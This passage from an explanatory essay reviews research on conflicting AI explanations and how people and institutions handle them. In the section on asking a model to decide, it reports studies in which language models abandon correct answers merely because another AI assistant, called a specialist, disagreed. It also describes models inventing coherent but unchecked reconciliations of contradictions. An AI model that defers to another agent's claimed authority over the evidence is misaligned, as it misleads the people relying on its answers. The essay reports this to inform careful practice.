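If accuracy stays the same while $o$ falls, then $a$ must fall too, and people reject one extra right prediction for every extra wrong one. If the dissent made people 15 percentage points less likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong, their accuracy would fall by only 3 points, which is too small a drop to detect reliably with groups of 45. So these results could equally come from better judgement or from a general loss of trust.

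The dissent group reported the least trust in the AI's predictions, and many of its members wrote afterwards that they distrusted the suggestions. A few followed whichever model had highlighted more of the text, although the amount of highlighting has no obvious connection with being right.

The choice of reviews also made the second model look better than it would in practice. The researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, and chose a mix in which the main model was wrong, and the second model right, on 40%. Over the whole test set, the main model was right about 87% of the time and the second model 79%. Since each question had only two possible answers, exactly one model was right whenever they disagreed, and across the whole test set that was more often the main model. In ordinary use, someone swayed by the second model would probably swap a right answer for a wrong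 one more often than the reverse.

The experiment also didn't confirm that a single explanation increases overreliance, since people who saw one didn't accept significantly more wrong predictions than people who saw none. Highlighted words may be less persuasive than the fluent paragraphs that Theta gave, or the reviews may have been too difficult for the highlights to make much difference. Reingold and colleagues caution that their single task can't show how well dissent works in general.

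### Several answers side by side

An interface can also reveal disagreement without a second model, by sending the same question to one model several times and showing all the answers. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tried this with 19 participants at a university, most of them graduate students. Each participant considered a single question three times: once with one GPT-4 answer, once with ten answers, and once with ten answers in which similar passages were highlighted in matching colours. After each, they filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the model seemed.

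The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on any of these. But only four or five people considered each of the four questions, so this doesn't show that ten answers leave trust unchanged. Swoopes and colleagues mention the small sample as one possible reason for the result. Opposite reactions, which were common in the interviews, may also have cancelled out.

One of the questions was a logic puzzle about which of three people has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother. Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs, and Clarissa has a brother while Olive has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but in one set of ten GPT-4 answers printed in the paper, eight begin by naming Keira. Anyone who went along with the majority would have been wrong. Five of those eight answers also explain that Keira's brother must be younger than her, so a careful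 reader could have rejected them without solving the puzzle.

One participant who saw this kind of variation decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Others, working on different questions, took variation as a good sign. One thought that a model that offered so many different facts must be knowledgeable, even if some of them were false. Another, who asked for advice about work-life balance, trusted ten answers more than one because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". That is a poor reason for trust, because it would make the model seem more reliable the more its answers disagreed.

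The most relevant reactions came from the five people who asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and why. They saw the same answer each time, but the reasons varied in structure and focus. Some said the variation didn't reduce their trust because the main answer never changed. One said they wouldn't even check the answer on Google after getting it repeatedly.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to isolating explanation disagreement, though the reasons appear to have differed without contradicting each other. If people generally judge a model by whether its answer stays the same, a doctor who ran the prednisone case twice and saw "diabetes" both times could feel reassured, even though the two explanations should worry her. Five students are far too few to establish that people judge models this way, but it would be simple to test.

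Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, found a clear benefit from showing users how models' answers vary. They studied descriptions of photographs, which many blind people get from language models but can't easily check themselves. For example, a model might misread the dose on a medicine label. Some blind users already run the same photo through several apps and compare the results. The researchers automated this by having three models describe each photo three times. Their program merged the nine descriptions into one that included the variations, and summarised where the models agreed and disagreed.

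Fifteen blind and low-vision participants were 4.9 times as good at identifying unreliable claims when this system showed them variations in the descriptions as when they saw a single description. They also considered the descriptions less reliable, and 14 of the 15 preferred seeing the variations. The improvement in identifying unreliable claims is more directly useful than the preference, which isn't evidence of better decisions.

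The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Chen and colleagues tested whether people could identify particular doubtful claims, while Swoopes and colleagues used questionnaires about the model as a whole. The image system also showed users where the descriptions differed, so they had to find fewer of the differences themselves. But if all nine descriptions misread a label in the same way, the summary will show agreement.

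### What makes a conflict useful

People have to notice a conflict for it to help them. This may be harder with professional material than in these experiments, because a doctor or lawyer often has to work out that two statements are incompatible. Anyone can see that 64% is less than 83%, but seeing that "the patient's glucose was normal in March" contradicts "her diabetes began last year" requires knowing which test results the diagnosis depends on.

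People also need a way to settle the conflict once they have noticed it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when its answer conflicted with the linked sources. But when Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer. They answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any. Some of that difference may be due to other differences between people who open links and people who don't. The links were also relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's citations.

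Participants who could not verify the information relied on instinct. As one put it, "Without being able to verify info, my gut was my best answer." Someone who receives two different lists of reasons for a refused loan usually can't verify them either, and may choose the reason she finds easiest to believe or the one she can do something about.

Explanations can sometimes help people check an AI's answer. Reingold and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance. An explanation of a maze can show the path, and anyone can check whether it reaches the exit. For their own study, Reingold and colleagues chose hotel reviews because highlighted words don't prove who wrote a review. Most explanations in medicine, law and lending are more like the highlighted words than the maze path. For example, a statement that low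 income caused a loan refusal doesn't include evidence that it did.

Checking sources also takes time. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source, and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but did not open them. More than half (189 of 308) never opened one. They were answering trivia questions for a fixed payment, and a doctor has better reasons to be careful. But she may also have patients waiting, and her sources will take longer to read than a web page that answers a trivia question.

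A specialist is more likely to recognise a false premise in an explanation, but her stronger expectations about what the right explanation looks like may also mislead her. The data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study often chose the explanation that matched their intuition. Professional training is not always enough either, since a biased model still misled clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment when its explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

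### When doubt does more harm than good

A warning that makes people doubt wrong answers may make them doubt right ones as well. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's answers are wrong, and that showing people a conflict lowers their acceptance of wrong answers by $w$ percentage points and of right answers by $r$. If every rejected right answer leads to an error, and every rejected wrong answer avoids one, the conflict reduces the total number of errors only when

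$$p\,w > (1-p)\,r.$$

Theta was wrong half the time, so any warning that affected its wrong answers more than its right ones would help. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, a warning would help only if $w$ were more than nine times $r$. Experiments often use unreliable models or unusually hard questions because they would otherwise produce too few wrong answers to study. This makes doubt look more useful than it would be with a better model.

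Sources passed this test easily in Kim and colleagues' experiment when there was no explanation. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by about 6, so they would have helped regardless of Theta's accuracy. We cannot estimate $r$ for contradictory explanations because none accompanied a right answer. The hotel review study reported that people accepted fewer wrong predictions, with no clear change in accuracy, as we would expect if $p\,w$ and $(1-p)\,r$ were about equal.

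The formula treats all errors alike, which no hospital or bank would do. A doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis of diabetes because its explanation keeps changing might order one more blood test, which would do the patient little harm. The same doubt about a correct diagnosis of sepsis could delay urgent treatment. Doubting a wrong answer also helps less in real work than in these experiments, where rejecting it left only the right one. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one, and a lender who doubts a recommendation to refuse a loan still doesn't know whether the applicant can repay.

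## What can developers and institutions do about disagreement?

Developers can train a model so that its explanations conflict less, test each explanation against the model, show users the conflict, or ask a model or a person to settle it. Researchers have tried versions of all four, but have mostly measured the explanations rather than the decisions people make with them. Often the most useful thing a professional can do is look up the fact the explanations disagree on.

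### Training models to be consistent

Admoni and colleagues trained the models using their measurements of how far an answer and its explanation depend on the same words. For each answer, they paired the best-matching of its five explanations with the worst-matching one. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair and less likely to write the other.

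The gains were small. On commonsense questions, the average correlation between Llama 3.1's answers and explanations, measured with LIME, rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The worst of the five explanations improved from 0.05 to 0.08, and accuracy barely changed. A Qwen model hardly benefited, and its worst explanations went from 0.1083 to 0.1087. The bad examples were necessary, since training Llama only on the best explanations lowered its average to 0.11.

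Users would still have seen very different explanations after the training. For Llama 3.1, the gap between the best and worst of five explanations was 0.26 both before and after.

It's also doubtful that the explanations became more faithful in general. The improvements mostly disappeared when the researchers measured them with an attribution method that wasn't used in training. Admoni and colleagues argue that the models hadn't just adapted to the quirks of one method, because a second similarity measure improved too. But both measures use the same attribution scores, so both could improve even if the models had only adapted to that method.

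Earlier work tried to make attribution methods agree with each other. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets to minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction error} + \lambda\times\text{disagreement between two explanations}.$$

A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to agreement between two explanations, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and less to accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two put 96% of feature pairs in the same order on a housing dataset, up from 87%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although the training had used neither. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

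Training a network so that explanation methods agree probably works by making the network simpler. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients match if the model's slope never changes, so the training may reduce disagreement by pushing the network towards a straight line. A bank could benefit if it used the simpler network for its decisions, but it would learn nothing about the network it already has.

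Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that agreement between explanations doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. A system that gave "low income" as the reason for every refusal would never produce conflicting explanations, even if the model didn't use income. If training rewards only agreement, that system gets a perfect score. Applicants and auditors would also no longer see the conflicting explanations that might have made them suspicious.

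Averaging two explanations can fail in a similar way. For "not" in "not bad", the average of the removal score and the Shapley value is −0.125, which is neither the effect of deleting the word nor its share of the review's score.

But averaging does help with sampling error, as in Alice's two SHAP lists, although halving the error takes about four times as many runs.

### Testing an explanation against the model

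A tester can compare two explanations by changing the factor each one names and running the model again. Suppose that a bank uses a language model to screen applications, and the model refuses a man who wants $92,000 for a business venture. One explanation blames the amount, and another blames the venture. The tester runs five versions of the application 50 times each, with these invented results:

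| Version of the application | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 |
| Reworded, with the same facts | 46 |
| Purpose changed to home repairs | 44 |
| Amount cut to $46,000 | 18 |
| Purpose and amount both changed | 4 |

The reworded version shows how much the results vary when nothing important has changed. Changing the purpose alone makes no more difference than rewording, so a tester who changed one factor at a time would conclude that the venture didn't matter. But once the amount is lower, changing the purpose cuts refusals from 18 to 4. The large amount was enough to cause a refusal by itself, which hid the effect of the venture. Both explanations named a real influence, but the man should start by asking for less.

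This test took 250 runs for one applicant and still can't detect small effects. When the model refuses about 90% of the time, chance alone can easily produce a difference between two sets of 50 runs of up to about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} = 0.12,$$

or 12 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point effect would take almost 300 runs of each version. A file with ten factors also has 45 pairs of factors that might hide each other's effects.

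The test can miss a factor if the tester measures the wrong output. In the prednisone case, deleting the drug from the notes probably wouldn't change the answer, "diabetes", even though one of the explanations depends on the drug. To detect its influence, the tester would have to ask about the cause or the treatment, which the doctor didn't ask about. An edit can also produce a file that makes no sense, such as notes about reducing the dose of a steroid the patient never took. The model's response to that file may be weak evidence of how it handled the original.

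Sun, Warren and colleagues used a test that requires less work per explanation (*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, 2025). They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input, measured how much the model's uncertainty changed, and checked whether the written explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention words with large effects more often than words with small effects. A program can run the whole test, but doctors and lenders rarely want to know how a random adjective affects the model.

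Sun (2026) concludes in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, that no single measure of explanation quality is enough for every task. A bank that runs only one kind of test should therefore be cautious about calling an explanation faithful.

### Showing people the conflict

Contradictions can stop some people from accepting a wrong answer, but people have to find them first. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) watched five people check a model's claims by generating several answers. One said that comparing more than three was too much.

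RELIC is a tool that automatically compares several answers a model gives to the same prompt. It splits the main answer into separate claims and turns each claim into a question. Another model searches the other samples for answers to that question, and the tool groups answers that mean the same thing. Coloured bars show how many samples support or contradict each claim, and users can click through to the relevant sentences.

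Ten people used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone. Some dealt with conflicts by making the text vaguer. For example, when the model's samples named different places in Massachusetts as his birthplace, two people kept only the state. The participants rated RELIC 5.7 out of 7 for ease of use but rated their confidence while using it only 4.6. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have caught as many errors with a search engine.

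Participants also interpreted the same bars differently. One would delete any claim that most samples left out, while another would keep a detail unless a sample contradicted it. A hospital that introduced such a tool would need to teach its staff what the bars mean.

RELIC compares facts in answers, but Cheng and colleagues suggest extending it to a model's reasoning and rejecting predictions whose explanations contradict each other. Rejecting them is too strict, because there is very little evidence that such predictions are wrong more often when the answer stays the same. In the prednisone case, it would be better to show the doctor that 11 of 20 explanations assume high glucose before the drug and nine assume normal glucose, so that she knows which test result to look up. She shouldn't go with the majority, because all 20 explanations come from the same model and may share its mistakes.

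Sun and colleagues developed a different kind of display called CLUE, which explains why a model is unsure about a claim by pointing to conflicts in the evidence. The model must decide whether two passages support a claim, refute it or do neither. From the probabilities $p_i$ it gives these three verdicts, CLUE calculates its uncertainty:

$$u = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The uncertainty score is zero when the model is certain and highest when the three verdicts are equally likely. CLUE then uses the model's attention scores to find pairs of phrases that the model linked strongly, and a second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the first model writes an explanation based on the three most important pairs.

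Sun and colleagues used their word-insertion test on three models and two datasets, one of them about health claims. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation between a word's effect on the model's uncertainty and its appearance in the explanation was between −0.13 and −0.03. The better version of CLUE raised the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.10, which is still weak.

Twelve people also ranked three explanations of each claim, two of them from versions of CLUE. They put a CLUE explanation first for overall quality 68% of the time, compared with about 67% expected from random rankings. CLUE did somewhat better on helpfulness (73%) and on avoiding repetition (76%). Nobody measured whether the explanations helped people judge the claims correctly.

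CLUE would suit a patient's file in which one note records high glucose last year and another says she has no history of it. It would help less with the meaning of "landscaping", where two explanations can use the same clause and application form but reason differently. It also needs the model's internal attention scores, which companies that sell access to closed models don't usually provide.

### Asking a model to decide

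A hospital with many conflicts might ask another model to settle them, or ask the original model to reconsider. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested how well models reconsider. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medical research abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to contain the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another AI assistant, specialized in the field, had given the opposite answer, but they included no reasons from that assistant.

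Accuracy fell from 0.873 to 0.793 in medicine and from 0.859 to 0.770 in law. It fell less for four newer models, from 0.904 to 0.873 in medicine and from 0.885 to 0.837 in law. But Tang and Lin tested the newer models on only 250 questions and with different prompts, so part of the difference may not reflect progress.

The models lost accuracy when they reconsidered because most of their answers were already right, which is also why a warning can harm people who use a reliable system. GPT-4o-mini was right 87% of the time, so reconsidering would have helped only if it had changed wrong answers at more than 6.7 times the rate of right ones, but it changed them at only 1.7 times the rate.

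This was a harsh test, because the other assistant always disagreed and was therefore wrong whenever the model was right. A real second reviewer would agree with most right answers. If the reviewer is exactly as accurate as the model, each of them is right in half of their disagreements on yes-or-no questions. Let $h$ be the share of right answers that the model abandons and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If those rates stayed the same, the model would end up with the right answer in a share

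$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-h) + \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

of disagreements. The last column of the table gives this estimate, and flipping a coin would score 50%.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) | Right choice in an even dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.9% | 28.2% | −11.0 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.3% | 26.1% | −16.1 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 22.6% | −6.8 | 56% |
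| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 15.5% | 62.0% | −2.3 | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.4% | 65.6% | −1.9 | 77% |
| GPT-5.6-terra (newer) | 12.6% | 22.2% | −8.8 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (newer) | 1.4% | 14.8% | +0.4 | 57% |

When each side of a dispute is equally likely to be right, most of these models would pick the correct side only slightly more often than chance. The two small open models did much better, and it isn't clear why. The estimates for the newer models are especially rough because each had only about 27 wrong answers to correct.

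Models sometimes abandoned correct answers even when the other assistant wasn't called a specialist. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the dissent was anonymous and 16.9% when the other assistant was called a specialist. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 22.0% when the dissent was anonymous.

Conflicting explanations come with reasons, so Tang and Lin's tests with arguments are more relevant. When the specialist gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers but abandoned 27.7% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. If each side were right in half of the disputes, those rates would give the right answer 71% of the time, but this estimate rests on only about 20 wrong answers. Arguments seem to have helped the model recognize its mistakes, but they also led it to abandon more right answers.

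Instructions can limit the harm. When Tang and Lin told three of the models to revise an answer only if the excerpt supported the change, the models abandoned 76 right answers instead of 171 and corrected 45 wrong ones instead of 39. They still lost more right answers than they gained, and the instruction helped less when the specialist gave an argument.

These results are a good reason not to let a model settle disputes automatically, but they don't show how well people would do. A doctor can look for an old test result, whereas the models could only reread the excerpt, but she may also defer to a specialist's title, as some of the models did. The study also dealt with conflicting answers rather than different explanations for the same answer. Choosing between such explanations means judging the reasons themselves, and researchers usually have no answer key for those.

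A model might also explain a conflict away. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested whether 13 models could make contradictory statements compatible. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday" can both be true if she buys it for her coworkers. The best model succeeded 63% of the time, as judged by another model. The explanations had to be coherent, but nobody could check whether they were true. In the prednisone case, a model could reconcile the two explanations by supposing that the laboratory mixed up last year's samples. The doctor would then have a coherent explanation and less reason to look for the result.

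### Using a model that people can read

When the data are already in a table, an institution can avoid some conflicts by using a model that people can read directly. A points scorecard, for instance, adds up a separate contribution from each factor:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

In a scorecard, changing one factor has the same effect whatever the others are, so the interactions that caused the conflict over "not bad" can't occur. The lender can also read each factor's contribution off the scorecard instead of estimating it with LIME or sampling.

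Some choices remain, such as whom to compare a refused applicant with and how to divide the points between correlated factors.

A simpler model may be less accurate. The neural networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained outperformed logistic regression on all three datasets. Besides logistic regression, readable designs include lists of rules and additive models in which each factor can have a curved effect. A lender should compare these designs with the complex model on its own data, since the loss of accuracy may be small.

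Free text is harder because somebody has to turn it into columns first. If a language model does this, it may record a rise in income as permanent in one run and as a one-off bonus in the next. The scorecard would then give a clear explanation based on a doubtful entry. Still, a loan officer can check one entry against a payslip more easily than she can check a paragraph of reasoning. Contracts don't offer the same advantage, because anyone filling in a column for whether building a sunken trampoline counts as "landscaping" would have to decide the question in dispute.

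### What to do when two explanations conflict

An institution could combine these responses in the following procedure. The last column gives the evidence for each step.

| Step | In the prednisone case | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that both explanations concern the same file, model, prompt and answer. | Both runs used the same notes and gave "diabetes". | Huang and colleagues showed that asking for an explanation can change the answer. |
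| 2. Ask whether the conflict changes what anyone should do. If not, record it and carry on. | It does, because the treatments differ. | Untested. |
| 3. Check that the explanations answer the same question. | Both say when her high glucose began. | Calculations show that different questions can have different correct answers. Nobody has tested whether staff would notice. |
| 4. Look up the fact that the explanations disagree about. | Find last year's glucose result. | Partly tested. Sources reduced overreliance among the lay participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment. |
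| 5. If someone needs to know what drove the model, change the factors separately and together, and include a reworded version. | The doctor can skip this, but a lender writing to a refused applicant can't. | Researchers have run such tests on models, sometimes without adequate controls. Nobody has shown that they improve decisions. |
| 6. Have a responsible person decide from the evidence and record both explanations. | The doctor decides, and consults the lung specialist about the prednisone. | Untested with people. Tang and Lin's results count against leaving this to a model. |
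| 7. Later, compare error rates for outputs with and without conflicting explanations. | Check whether her diabetes continued after the prednisone course. | Untested when the answer stays the same. |

In an emergency, the doctor should treat the patient before working through the list. For routine cases, a hospital can't run hundreds of tests on every patient's notes, so it could reserve step 5 for complaints and a sample of cases. A lender has a stronger reason to use that step routinely, because the reasons it gives must be accurate by law.

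Step 7 needs a comparison group, so staff would also have to rerun the model on some cases where nobody noticed a conflict. If they looked only at the conflicts that worried a doctor or loan officer, they would mostly be measuring which cases seem suspicious to people.
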